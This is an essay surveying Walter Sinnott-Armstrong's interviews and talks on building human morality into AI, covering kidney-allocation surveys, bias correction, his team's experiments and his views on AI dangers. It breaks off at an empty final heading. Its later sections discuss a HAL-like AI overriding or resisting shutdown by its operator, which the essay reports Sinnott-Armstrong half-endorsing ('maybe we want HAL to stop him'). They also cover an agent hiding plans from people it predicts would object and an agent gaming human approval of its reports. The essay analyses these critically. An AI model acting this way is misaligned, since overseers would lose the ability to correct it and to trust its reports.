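# Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's interviews, podcasts and public talks on moral AI

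## Who Sinnott-Armstrong is and what the public record contains

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong is an American philosopher at Duke University. He works on practical ethics, which deals with real moral choices, and moral psychology, which studies how people make them. Since at least 2016 he has argued in talks and interviews that computers can learn how people judge right and wrong, and could then help them judge better. His usual example is a hospital that has one kidney and several patients who need it. In 2024 he published *Moral AI and How We Get There* with the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and a series of podcasts and lectures followed.

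Sinnott-Armstrong comes from Memphis, studied at Amherst College, took his doctorate at Yale in 1982 and taught at Dartmouth College until 2009, according to a summer lecture notice, Osher at Dartmouth's *How Can We Build Human Morality Into AI?* (2026). He has held a chair in practical ethics at Duke since 2010. His faculty profile, Duke University's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*, also lists posts in the law school and in psychology and neuroscience, and books including *Moral Skepticisms* and *Clean Hands*, a study of scrupulosity with Jesse Summers. He runs experiments in the Moral Attitudes and Decisions laboratory, which may help explain why his approach to AI starts from surveys rather than a moral theory. He is also used to lay audiences. More than a million people have registered for *Think Again*, the online course on reasoning that he teaches with Ram Neta.

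Sinnott-Armstrong first programmed a computer in 1971 and has sat on hospital ethics committees, according to his interview with the journalist Richard Sergay. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a funder of the research, has published the transcript. The committee work influenced his argument. He recalls that members would reach a consensus and still not know whether they were right, because they had nothing to check their decisions against.

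Sergay also interviewed the two co-authors, who were then at Duke. Schaich Borg directed a master's programme in data science there and had come to the study of moral judgment through neuroscience. She had studied rats that give up something they want to spare another rat a shock, and clinical psychopaths who could nearly always say what was right but did not do it. That gap between judgment and behaviour shapes her part of the project, which is to find out how a machine can present moral advice so that people will take it. Conitzer held a chair in new technologies and taught computer science, economics and philosophy. He works on the algorithms that match kidney donors with patients, and on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. He and Sinnott-Armstrong had begun talking before Schaich Borg arrived at Duke.

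Their book is about whether people can build and use AI ethically, according to Practical Ethics' *Moral AI And How We Get There with Prof Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*, an Oxford blog post. The University of Oxford's *Moral AI*, a notice of one of the lectures that followed, calls it a trade book, meaning one for general readers. The lecture's abstract, in St Cross College's *Moral AI and How We Get There* (2024), is the best short summary of what he covers under the book's title. It begins with the benefits of AI and then names four dangers: harm, the invasion of privacy, worse social injustice and weaker responsibility. It then turns to proposals for keeping the benefits while reducing the dangers, focusing mainly on a method for building "idealised human morality" into AI systems.

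### The two meanings of "moral AI"

When Sergay asked what the project was called, Sinnott-Armstrong answered that the team usually just said "moral artificial intelligence", and that the name suited them because it was ambiguous. It can mean AI that does things people regard as moral, or AI with morality built in, so that "the system itself is making moral judgments".

The two meanings are separate. A speech recogniser makes no moral judgments, but Conitzer pointed out to Sergay that it may work well for speakers of the majority dialect and badly for a minority, which raises a moral question about using it. And people could still misuse a program that predicted moral judgments perfectly. Sinnott-Armstrong connects the two meanings by proposing machines that make moral judgments as a way to make the use of AI morally acceptable. In PhilEvents' *The Moral AI and How We Get There* (2024), the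 notice of an online seminar at the University of Porto, he responds to the complaint that medical AI is too likely to cause harm and unfairness by arguing that building human moral values into the system would make its decisions safer and more ethical. Someone could share his goal but reject his method, for instance by preferring strict limits on where hospitals may use AI at all.

Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that the team wanted to find out which uses of AI are "ethically acceptable to people" and which uses the researchers themselves think are justified. A survey can answer only the first question, and he insists that the two answers may differ. He said that a century ago some people saw nothing wrong with a husband raping his wife, but they were mistaken, and the belief has changed since then while the wife's rights have not. He thinks the word "moral" is impossible to define, but said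 the part of morality that concerns the project consists of reducing harm to others and respecting their rights.

Sinnott-Armstrong has also asked whether an AI could have moral status, so that it would be possible to wrong it. Neither meaning covers this question, which he discussed at a conference whose recording is on Oxford's podcast service, with a file name that suggests June 2019. He said an entity has moral status to the extent that four things are true of it on the same basis as they are of normal adult humans: some ways of treating it are wrong, others have moral reasons not to treat it in those ways, it has rights, and moral rules protect it. On this account, moral status comes in degrees. It can be broader or narrower, since a baby has a right not to suffer pain but no right to crawl wherever it likes. It can also be stronger or weaker, so he would save a toddler before a turtle,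 and a turtle before a tulip.

He then argued that a future AI could have intelligence, free will, moral agency and at least one kind of consciousness, and so some degree of moral status. Moral agency, the ability to act on moral reasons, was the hard case because he thought it required understanding those reasons. A philosopher in the audience objected that understanding another creature's pain involves an immediate awareness of what pain is, and not just a grasp of its implications. Sinnott-Armstrong replied that understanding a reason means being able to extend it to new situations, draw inferences from it and connect it with other information, all of which computers can do. Much of the second meaning of "moral AI" depends on whether a machine that feels nothing could make moral judgments in the full sense, as his view implies, or could only predict them, as the objector's view implies.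 Conitzer's remarks to Sergay about the algorithms of the time fit the more modest description. He said that a kidney is just zeros and ones to a kidney-matching program. Sinnott-Armstrong did not claim that the team's own system was any different, and said that his argument applied only to future AI.

He was also reluctant to grant any AI the full moral status of a human, because software can copy itself. He imagined HAL, the computer in *2001*, in a dispute with two astronauts. If each of the three had one vote, the astronauts would win, but HAL could then copy itself and outvote them.

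### What remains of each appearance

The Sergay interview is the fullest statement of Sinnott-Armstrong's case. The transcript has no date, but Stories of Impact (2020), the foundation's podcast, released an episode with the same three researchers on 23 September 2020. The content fits that date, since Sinnott-Armstrong's examples of what computers can do are Go programs and IBM's Watson, and chatbots built on large language models do not come up. The interview therefore predates both ChatGPT and the book, and it is weak evidence of what he now thinks about such chatbots.

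It is especially useful because Sergay pressed him, and he made concessions that rarely appear in an abstract. He acknowledged that an early demonstration had predicted people's choices better than chance but less well than the team had hoped, and that the program was "nowhere near ready for real practice".

The transcript also identifies each speaker by initials, and the three researchers do not always agree. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that a single morality applies to all humans, whether or not they recognise it. When Sergay asked Schaich Borg whether there was a universal definition of morality, she said no, and called morality "a very personal thing" that each of us defines. The questions were not quite the same, and he also doubts that anyone can define the word. But on his view a whole society can be wrong about morality, which is harder to say on hers. They also stress different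 failings. He lists ignorance, confusion and bias, while she talks about tiredness, and in her slides for the National Academies the aim is to recover what a person's "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would think right. Her statements therefore can't be assumed to reflect his views, and the book is not a record of his views alone.

The 2019 conference talk also has a full transcript, including the questions, but the captions contain errors. "Sentience" appears as "Cynthia's" in one place and "Sophia" in another, and "AI" appears as "air". The argument is still easy to follow, but single words are not safe to quote. The talk is also exploratory, since Sinnott-Armstrong told the audience that he was new to the topic and had not yet written the paper.

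The earliest talk was an open discussion that Sinnott-Armstrong led at Duke on 24 October 2016, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Joyce Er covered it for the student newspaper, in Duke Chronicle's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discusses artificial intelligence and morality* (2016). Er quotes him on the goal, an AI that "mimics human morality to avoid doomsdays" and improves our understanding of moral thinking. Other claims appear only in paraphrase, including that the United States should outlaw self-driving cars that favour the driver over pedestrians. The paraphrase is good evidence that he said something of the kind, but not of how he qualified it. He had probably spoken publicly on the subject before. Duke University's list of news items under his name includes one from July 2016 headed "The evolution of AI: Can morality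 be programmed?", and another from February 2019 about Duke experts who briefed congressional staff on AI, though the headline doesn't show what he told them.

Abstracts are available for several of his lectures. CEPPA (2022), the ethics centre at the University of St Andrews, announced a May 2022 talk there, "How to Build Morality into AI", about designing AI to predict what humans would judge immoral. The Porto and Dartmouth abstracts are in the first person, so they can be read as his own account of what he meant to argue, though they don't show what he said on the day or how he answered objections. The June 2024 Porto abstract covers only medical applications, namely kidney allocation and dementia. The Dartmouth notice, two years later, again lists findings on kidneys and dementia, and adds criminal law, transport, business and the military as future applications. He had already mentioned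 bail, sentencing and autonomous weapons to Sergay, so criminal law and the military were not new topics for him.

The text accompanying the 2024 podcasts, by contrast, comes from producers. Stories of Impact (2024) brought the three researchers back on 19 March, with a note that OpenAI partly funds the kidney project. In May Sinnott-Armstrong made a short video in Oxford with Edmond Awad, who had worked on the Moral Machine, a large online survey about dilemmas for driverless cars. In June he talked to David Edmonds about whether AI can help with hard moral decisions, in Philosophy Bites' *Walter Sinnott Armstrong on AI and Morality*. The Infopoint podcast followed in July, and the summary in Audible's *Dr. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong* (2024) describes a 37-minute episode on AI, neuroethics and free will. Readers should rely on these summaries only for dates and topics, because an earlier one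 overstated what was said in the interview. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Machine Morality* (2021), the researchers' findings "have shown" that giving machines moral principles can deepen our understanding of our own morality. In the interview this was only a hope. Sinnott-Armstrong said nobody had yet worked out the computations behind moral judgment, and he thought programs like the team's could help.

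Two sets of recordings have no firm date. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Video Series*, Sinnott-Armstrong introduces a plan for a computer system and phone app that would improve moral judgment, and answers questions about whether it would make people morally lazy, whether someone might abuse it and whether it could take over the world. CuriosityU's *Are the Machines Taking Over?* is an hour-long class behind a login. The biography beside it lists two other books as his most recent, so the class probably predates *Moral AI*.

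Two other events are even less well documented. The poster in Weber State University's *Moral AI and How We Get There* gives only the title, time and place of an annual philosophy lecture in October 2024. CoalitionCCC's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, PhD* contains his speaker biography for a 2026 summit in California, but no topic for his talk.

| Date | Appearance | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
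| 24 October 2016 | Discussion at Duke | Press report with quotations | Duke Chronicle |
| Undated | Oxford video series | Recordings, short description | Oxford Uehiro Centre |
| February 2019 | Briefing for congressional staff | Headline | Duke University |
| June 2019 (from file name) | Conference talk on moral status | Full transcript, faulty captions | Sinnott-Armstrong |
| Podcast September 2020 | Interview with Richard Sergay | Full transcript, undated | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
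| May 2022 | Talk at St Andrews | Abstract | CEPPA |
| Undated, probably before 2024 | Online class | Recording behind login, description | CuriosityU |
| 19 March 2024 | Second Templeton podcast | Recording, producers' summary | Stories of Impact |
| May 2024 | Video with Edmond Awad | Recording, short description | Practical Ethics |
| June 2024 | Podcast with David Edmonds | Recording, one-line summary | Philosophy Bites |
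| 26 June 2024 | Porto online seminar | First-person abstract | PhilEvents |
| 19 July 2024 | Infopoint podcast | Recording, producers' summary | Audible |
| 24 October 2024 | Weber State lecture | Poster | Weber State University |
| 22 November 2024 | St Cross lecture, Oxford | Abstract | St Cross College |
| 2026 | California summit | Speaker's biography | CoalitionCCC |
| 12 August 2026 | Dartmouth summer lecture | First-person abstract, written beforehand | Osher at Dartmouth |

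The table has no entry for 2025, but that is weak evidence that he gave no talks that year. His research continued. Duke University lists a conference paper of his from January 2026, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which starts from the problem that efforts to fit AI to people's moral preferences treat those preferences as fixed, though they often change. Sergay had made a similar point years earlier, when he suggested that a machine built a century ago would have had a quite different morality. Sinnott-Armstrong agreed and said he suspected the same would be true of a machine built today, "because we haven't got it all right yet".

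## How the talks explain building human morality into AI

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument for moral AI starts from three human errors, which he calls ignorance, confusion and bias. When people make moral decisions, they overlook facts they would think important, lose their way in complicated cases, and let likes and dislikes sway them. He defines bias as the influence of a factor that the person deciding thinks shouldn't affect the decision. In the interview that the Templeton World Charity Foundation published, he gave the example of someone who sits further from a Black stranger than from a white one, and doesn't want to be like that. He proposes using AI to hold people to standards they already have.

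Sinnott-Armstrong's 2021 paper with Joshua August Skorburg of the University of Guelph, *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, shows why kidney allocation suits him as a test case. It describes a surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. and told that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose who would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. The producers' summary in Audible's *Can AI make better doctors?* describes a similar scene with a liver.

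Sinnott-Armstrong sometimes calls this decision a kidney exchange, but Conitzer distinguished between the two when he spoke to Sergay. In an exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. Some swaps involve three or more patient-donor pairs, and there are so many possible combinations that some exchanges already use algorithms to search them.

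### From a survey to a committee meeting

The team starts by asking people which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney, rather than by choosing a moral theory. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that researchers then have to tidy the answers, fill gaps with features ethicists have proposed, and show the edited list to new participants. In their early surveys, the vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth. Almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant. People disagreed about dependents, mental health and criminal records.

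The next step is to find out how much each feature matters. Asking people directly works badly, because they seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much they matter. The researchers instead use pairwise comparisons, in which participants choose between patient A, favoured by one feature, and patient B, favoured by another. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that each person would make 30 to 50 such choices. A program would fit a model to them and predict the person's answers to ten new cases. If it got eight right, it would use the two mistakes to adjust itself and try another ten.

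He then imagined a hospital committee with ten members, ten decisions to make and one hour. The members look at the cases beforehand and note what they think. The computer, which has learned from their past decisions, predicts what they would decide if they were not ignorant, confused or biased. If its predictions differ from their views in only two cases, they can spend the hour on those two, though the committee still makes all ten decisions. They may conclude that the computer is wrong, in which case they enter their decision and the computer learns from it. Or they may realise that they overlooked something, or favoured a friend or a hospital donor.

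The plan saves time only if agreement between the committee and the computer is a good sign that the judgment is sound. It may not be, because a committee that has always neglected some important fact will produce a model that omits it too, and the two will agree. Much therefore depends on how the program uses the judgments people have made to infer the ones they would make if they avoided the three errors.

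### A worked example

The simplest case is the removal of a bias. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use a standard way of turning choices into numbers called the Bradley-Terry model. Each feature has a weight. For each feature, you subtract patient B's value from patient A's and multiply the result by the weight. The sum of these products is the score difference, *d*, and the probability that the person chooses A is

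P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A score difference of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a positive difference favours A. The following table uses invented numbers for a committee member whose past choices show that they count a criminal record heavily against a patient.

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Contribution to *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.10 | 20 | 15 | +0.5 |
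| Years on waiting list | 0.20 | 6 | 5 | +0.2 |
| Past violent crimes | −1.20 | 1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | −0.5 |

With *d* at −0.5, the probability of choosing A is about 38%, so the model predicts that the member will choose B. If the member said in the survey that a criminal record should not count, removing that row raises *d* to +0.7 and the probability of choosing A to about 67%. The computer can then show the member that A is the choice that fits their own standards.

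Deleting a row deals only with bias. It cannot supply a fact the member never knew or show what the member would conclude if they were thinking more clearly.

### From recorded to corrected judgments

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg present their method as a middle way between two others. One is the top-down approach, which applies general principles to cases. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are an example, but they don't settle what a robot should do when it can protect a victim only by injuring the attacker. A rule to minimise suffering might lead a machine to kill everyone, since the dead do not suffer. More flexible lists of duties avoid such results, but they use vague ideas like justice, and the duties conflict. The biggest difficulty is that philosophers disagree about which principles to put at the top.

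A bottom-up system starts from cases and has no principles. For example, a thousand people might each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and judge one another's, and a program would look for patterns. The authors objected that this would take a huge amount of data, since any word might turn out to matter, and that the program could not give reasons that people would recognise. Chatbots trained on vast quantities of text have since come into wide use, which has weakened the first objection more than the second.

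Their own method takes the categories from people and has a program learn how the categories combine. They call it a hybrid, though they admit that "supervised bottom-up" may be more accurate.

The idea of correction comes from ideal observer theory in moral philosophy. In the version the authors use, we are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it. Those three qualities are the opposites of the three errors. The authors model their predictions of such disapproval on an argument by the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who held that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers later tested Marshall's claim, and the authors consider it confirmed.

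They suggest doing the same with kidneys. Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information. If someone's answer changes and they agree that the new information is relevant, the second answer is closer to their real values. Researchers could measure confusion by describing patients by three, six or nine features. If a feature matters to a participant only when there are eight others, the participant may be confused or may be reasonably sensitive to context, and the authors concede that the two are hard to tell apart. They had not tried all of these tests, and none of the five studies described below corrects its participants' judgments for ignorance or confusion.

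### What the team's experiments found

The team gave an early demonstration at a computer science conference. They asked visitors to make judgments, built a model of each visitor and tried to predict the visitor's further choices. The results beat chance but disappointed the team. Sinnott-Armstrong gave Sergay no figures.

By then the team had also worked on kidney exchange. It presented the study at conferences in 2018, and the full version appeared as *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 100 people online which attributes should count, then built eight imaginary patients from the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs. They chose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and a 70-year-old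 who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission in 6.4%.

Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores, which their algorithm used only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of transplants. In simulations covering five years, the standard algorithm and the new one each matched about 62% of patients. But the new one matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, and it most affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match. The exact scores hardly mattered as long as the ranking stayed the same. The study showed that an algorithm can use the public's moral preferences, but the researchers advised against using these particular weights in a real exchange, which would need medical advice and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

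Later studies tested whether people have stable preferences for a model to learn. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answer when nearly everyone agreed about a case, but in controversial cases they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time.

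*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the test on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients with eight features. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20%, depending on the case, and was higher when more features pulled in opposite directions. For some participants, the weights also shifted. A model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both.

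This is awkward for a method that corrects people by their own standards, because it is unclear which session reveals those standards. Some participants relied on fewer features as time went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what they cared about, and the participants' choices alone don't show which. A model should ignore the change if they were tired but follow it if they had learned something. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

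In an earlier study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to explain their choices. Half used thresholds or treated a feature in other ways that a fixed weight cannot capture. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent was terrible whether it happened to one child or two. Others thought that having children should count only if the patient or the children were young. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

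The worked example above does not allow for such reasoning, since every extra year or crime counts the same whatever else is true of the patient. Sinnott-Armstrong had anticipated this problem in his paper with Skorburg, where he mocked subtracting four kilograms of fault from "five kilograms of dependents" and pointed out that having many children might not help a patient convicted of child abuse.

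The team has since built a model that allows for thresholds and for features that depend on one another. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested it on 55 people from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. It predicted about 90% of the choices held back for testing. Simple weighted models did almost as well, at 89 to 90%, but the new model shows more of how a person decides. For instance, it showed that one participant considered the years of life a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependents.

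A 90% success rate looks much better than the early demonstration, but it measures how well a model predicts the choices people actually made, errors included. A model that did equally well with real cases would disagree with an error-free committee about once in every ten decisions, so one of the two cases that the committee in Sinnott-Armstrong's story spends its hour on could easily be the computer's error. People also change their answers most in hard cases, where a committee would most want a check. A disagreement is still a good reason to discuss a case, which is the only use he proposes for it in the interview.

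### Whose morality, and is it right?

Sergay asked what would happen when communities disagree. Sinnott-Armstrong imagined that North Carolina wants a criminal record to count against a patient who needs a kidney and California does not. He did not want to tell either state that it was wrong. The hospitals receive state funding, he said, so each state could follow its own view for some years and see how it worked. Californians might notice that murderers were getting kidneys while people who had contributed to the community died. North Carolinians might notice that their rule disadvantaged African Americans, who he said made up most of the murderers in prison. He said he was "not sure that's so bad" if the two states never agreed.

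He denied that this makes morality merely local. In his view, everyone can accept a universal principle, for example that you should not cause the death of someone with moral rights without an adequate justification or excuse. Communities fill in the details, including what counts as causing death and which excuses are adequate. But people widely agree on the principle partly because it leaves so much open. He treats questions such as whether fetuses, prisoners or animals have rights as details, but they are among the things people argue about most.

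Sinnott-Armstrong did set one limit, saying it would be "horrendous" for a state to refuse kidneys to African Americans. His method seems unable to supply that limit. He defines a bias as a factor that people themselves reject, so a community that sincerely endorsed racial exclusion would have no bias to correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can reply that most of their participants do reject race as a factor. They also remark that one could exclude such features "on other grounds", but those grounds would have to come from moral argument, and the method's appeal is that it needs very little moral argument.

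People within one state disagree too. Conitzer compared the problem to voting, and Schaich Borg told Sergay that she was most nervous about representing everyone's views properly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say there are several competing ways to combine individual models, and it is unclear which is best. In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues add that a group model cannot represent people whose individual models are wrong. They suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue before settling on a policy.

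Another worry is that the method turns morality into an opinion poll. Sinnott-Armstrong's reply is a point he made when discussing marital rape, that people's beliefs about morality can change while morality stays the same. Yet when Sergay asked him whose morality would be the right one to build in, he answered "Corrected views of the group", which sounds as if correction makes a judgment right. He and Skorburg are more careful in their paper, where they treat the judgments of ideal observers as evidence of what is right and wrong and allow that even these judgments could be mistaken.

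The quality of the evidence depends on the kind of mistake people are making. Correction would have helped if more information or clearer thinking would have changed the minds of people who once accepted marital rape. But if the belief was one of their settled values, correction would not have changed it, and a machine would have predicted it accurately.

### Leaving race out of the data

Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that computers "can't be biased" if nobody enters the patient's race, whereas a doctor who sees a patient cannot help knowing it. Other parts of the same interview count against this claim. In his own story about North Carolina, a rule that mentions only criminal records has a racial effect. Schaich Borg also warned that training data often have unanticipated flaws that can end up in the algorithm, and that this could happen in the team's own project.

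By 2021 he was making a weaker claim. He and Skorburg wrote that hiding race from survey participants and from the AI can reduce bias, but that other information, such as a postcode, may stand in for race. They proposed comparing the chances of a Black patient and a white patient who are otherwise alike, and adjusting the system if those chances differ. That comparison requires someone to record race. Even then, they expected some bias to remain.

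The team's surveys may make the problem look smaller than it is. In *Moral Change or Noise?* the researchers drew most of the imaginary patients' features at random, so no feature could be used to predict another. Real patients' features are often related, so a model that worked fairly on the survey could still produce unequal results in a hospital. Sinnott-Armstrong's definition of bias also excludes some rules that many people would call biased. If North Carolinians learned about the racial effect of their rule and decided to keep it, the rule would not be biased by his definition.

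### The 2022 and 2024 versions

Sinnott-Armstrong's method is nearly the same in the two abstracts that describe it best. The University of Edinburgh's notice for a seminar on 12 May 2022, *How to Build Morality into AI*, describes an AI that predicts what people would judge immoral if they were "informed, rational, and impartial". In the June 2024 abstract for Porto, listed on PhilEvents, he proposes to survey people's judgments and correct them for ignorance, confusion and partiality. He also explains more of the philosophy behind the method there and promises "initial empirical results".

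Sinnott-Armstrong seems to have chosen his examples of proposed uses to suit the audience. The Edinburgh list includes end-of-life care, hiring, pretrial release, autonomous vehicles and weapons. The 2024 Porto abstract covers only medical uses, but that seminar was part of a series on medical AI, and the 2026 Dartmouth notice includes the wider uses again.

A more important difference is that both abstracts describe an AI that makes decisions, while in the interview with Sergay he stressed a computer that advises a committee. In the Edinburgh abstract the AI uses its predictions "when making its choices", and in the Porto one he wants to build human values into an "AI decisionmaker". He had told Sergay that vehicles and weapons were a much harder problem than kidneys and decades away, partly because a car would have to work out from its sensors who was on the pavement. Vehicles and weapons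 also leave no time for a committee to meet. A hospital can spend an hour on the two cases where the computer disagrees, but a car would have to act on the prediction at once, even if it was wrong.

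## What the talks say about the dangers of AI

A car that acted on a wrong moral prediction might kill a pedestrian. Sinnott-Armstrong has also talked about AI killing everyone. At Duke in 2016, he said that one aim of copying human morality was to avoid "doomsdays", and Er reports that he discussed how to program AI not to eliminate the human race. In his 2024 abstract for St Cross College, he listed harm, the invasion of privacy, social injustice and weaker responsibility as dangers, but not extinction.

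### From doomsdays to everyday harms

The occasions explain part of the difference. The Future of Life Institute paid for the 2016 discussion, so doomsday was an obvious subject. The St Cross lecture had the same title as the book, and its four dangers match, in order, the subjects of chapters 2 to 5, which are safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility. The safety chapter covers extinction, so "harm" in the lecture may have included it too.

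In their book, Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors do not settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction. According to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, they quote Stephen Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race". They contrast this with the view of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reviewers found the authors "slightly more sanguine" about an apocalypse than they were. In *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a Polish review of the book, Szczęch (2025) reports that the relevant chapter presents the destruction of humanity as the greatest fear but a theoretical possibility, then moves on to phishing, bot farms, deepfakes, military AI and social media.

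Three people wrote the book, so it is hard to tell how much of this balance is Sinnott-Armstrong's own. Conitzer had told Sergay that most researchers agreed superintelligent AI (AI far more intelligent than people) "isn't exactly on our doorstep". He added that a system with a narrower understanding of the world than ours might still displace us if we were careless. So doubting AI's present abilities is not enough reason to dismiss the danger.

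The book's examples, as Szczęch summarises them, explain what the other three dangers in the abstract involve:

- **Privacy.** The authors discuss DeepNude, a program for "undressing" people in photographs, and face recognition at protests and religious gatherings. They also point out that removing names from a database gives little protection, since anyone who combines several databases can identify almost everybody.
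- **Injustice.** Some American courts use AI to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. The systems have biases, as judges do, and their workings are so complicated that defendants have no practical way to challenge a recommendation.
- **Responsibility.** In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. The woman in the driver's seat had looked away from the road, and the pedestrian was crossing where she should not have been. The developers had not allowed for people crossing there, Uber had ignored earlier problems, and the state had not supervised the company's safety standards. The authors do not decide who was to blame, but they warn that unclear responsibility leaves companies with less reason to improve and makes it harder to compensate victims.

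Sinnott-Armstrong continued to discuss the larger danger for some time after 2016. In 2019 he said that giving full moral status to AI that can copy itself could be disastrous for humans. The Oxford Uehiro Centre advertised its undated videos with the question of whether moral AI could take over the world. By 2022, in his abstract for CEPPA, he was writing more broadly about AI's "worst decisions, which are harmful, unfair, or otherwise morally wrong", which could include both a biased bail decision and a massacre.

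Sinnott-Armstrong's emphasis has changed, since he now introduces the subject through harms that AI already causes. It is much less clear whether he has changed his mind about extinction. The notices for his 2024 appearances are short, and some, like the one from Practical Ethics, mention no dangers. Penguin called the book "reassuring", but publishers write such descriptions to sell books. His most detailed remarks on AI takeover are still those he made to Sergay in about 2020.

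### Why he expects a moral machine to stay moral

In the interview published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Sinnott-Armstrong first warned against badly chosen goals, saying that a machine told to minimise harm might do so by killing everyone. He concluded that programmers should instead give machines the goal of doing what intelligent and unbiased people would think right. If they did that, he said, "I'm not sure what the downsides are".

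Sergay asked whether a machine might learn to make decisions of its own. Sinnott-Armstrong replied that a learning program needs a goal from its programmers. To build a program that plays Go, they tell it what counts as winning, and it works out a strategy. A chess program designed to checkmate its opponent will not suddenly try to checkmate its own side. In the same way, he argued, a program designed to mimic human morality is unlikely to invent its own. He acknowledged that this could happen in theory, depending on the programming.

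Sinnott-Armstrong also thought that if the machine did drift, people would notice by running new surveys and comparing the answers with its judgments. He expected faults to be easier to find and fix in a computer than in a hospital committee, whose members may be sincerely mistaken about why they decided as they did.

Sergay also asked whether the team was building a HAL, like the one in *2001*. Sinnott-Armstrong said no, but asked why we trust Dave, the astronaut who opposes it. He said the computer should not go against Dave if almost everyone would agree with Dave's moral judgment. But if Dave is acting for his own benefit and against everyone else's, "maybe we want HAL to stop him". If the computer's attempt to avoid being switched off conflicts with human interests, human interests should come first.

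This goes well beyond advising a committee. To stop Dave, a machine must control something he needs, as HAL controls the doors of the spacecraft. It must also judge which kind of Dave it is dealing with, and if it gets that wrong, he cannot overrule it. It might resist him for moral reasons as well as selfish ones. In his 2019 talk, Sinnott-Armstrong described the dispute as one about the mission, which HAL wanted to continue and the humans wanted to stop. People often think it is right to override someone to prevent serious harm, and a machine that had learned this from them might refuse to be switched off in the middle of important work.

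A HAL that follows the majority can also go wrong because, as Sinnott-Armstrong insists, whole societies can be wrong about morality. In such a society, it might stop the one person who was right. Correcting the majority's judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias would not always prevent this.

### Predicting a judgment and acting on it

The chess argument is convincing for the kind of program the team has built, which only predicts which of two patients a person would choose. It cannot allocate a kidney or make plans. Schaich Borg told Sergay that the team was building AI "with a small i", and that its goal would always be to predict what you would call right or wrong. Conitzer said that the team's systems so far simply encoded people's preferences, "and that's that". A program like this could not take over the world, though it could still do harm by giving a committee bad advice.

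A company gives an AI agent a task, such as managing a hospital's supplies, and the agent chooses the steps and carries them out. Predicting what people would call immoral might help it behave well, but only if its design made it act on the prediction. The psychopaths Schaich Borg studied knew what to say but did not act on it. Similarly, an agent that scored high on survey questions might predict that people would object to a plan and then look for a way to hide the plan from them.

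The comparison with chess also makes specifying the goal look too easy. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so a program can tell from the board whether it has won. Nobody can check a moral judgment that way, so programmers have to reward something they can measure, such as agreement with people's answers. The measure can differ from the goal even in chess. If programmers rewarded a program for every piece it captured, because captures are common and easy to count, it might learn to delay checkmate to capture more pieces. This would happen because the programmers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, not because the program's goal changed during training.

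Sinnott-Armstrong gave a similar example in 2019. He said that a bottom-up program that learns from people's own descriptions of problems may learn to predict a verdict partly from whether a description contains more definite than indefinite articles. The choice of articles has nothing to do with why the act was wrong, so the program could do well on familiar cases and then fail when someone described the same act in different words.

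His own method avoids that shortcut because the program is given only features that people have chosen as relevant. But nobody can list in advance every feature an agent will meet in the world. If trainers reward an agent whenever people approve of its reports, it may learn to write reports that win approval, whether or not it did the work properly. This could happen even if everyone involved intended the agent to follow human morality.

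In the same talk he said that a future AI could set itself goals that its programmers had not anticipated, and he argued that it might have a right to pursue them. But the chess argument depends on a machine's original goal being a reliable guide to what it will do later, and for such an AI it would not be. The two remarks are consistent only if the chess argument is limited to simple systems like the team's. His warning about minimising harm applies more widely, to any goal that programmers state too simply, and "match human judgment" could be one of them.

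### Surveys and inspection as safeguards

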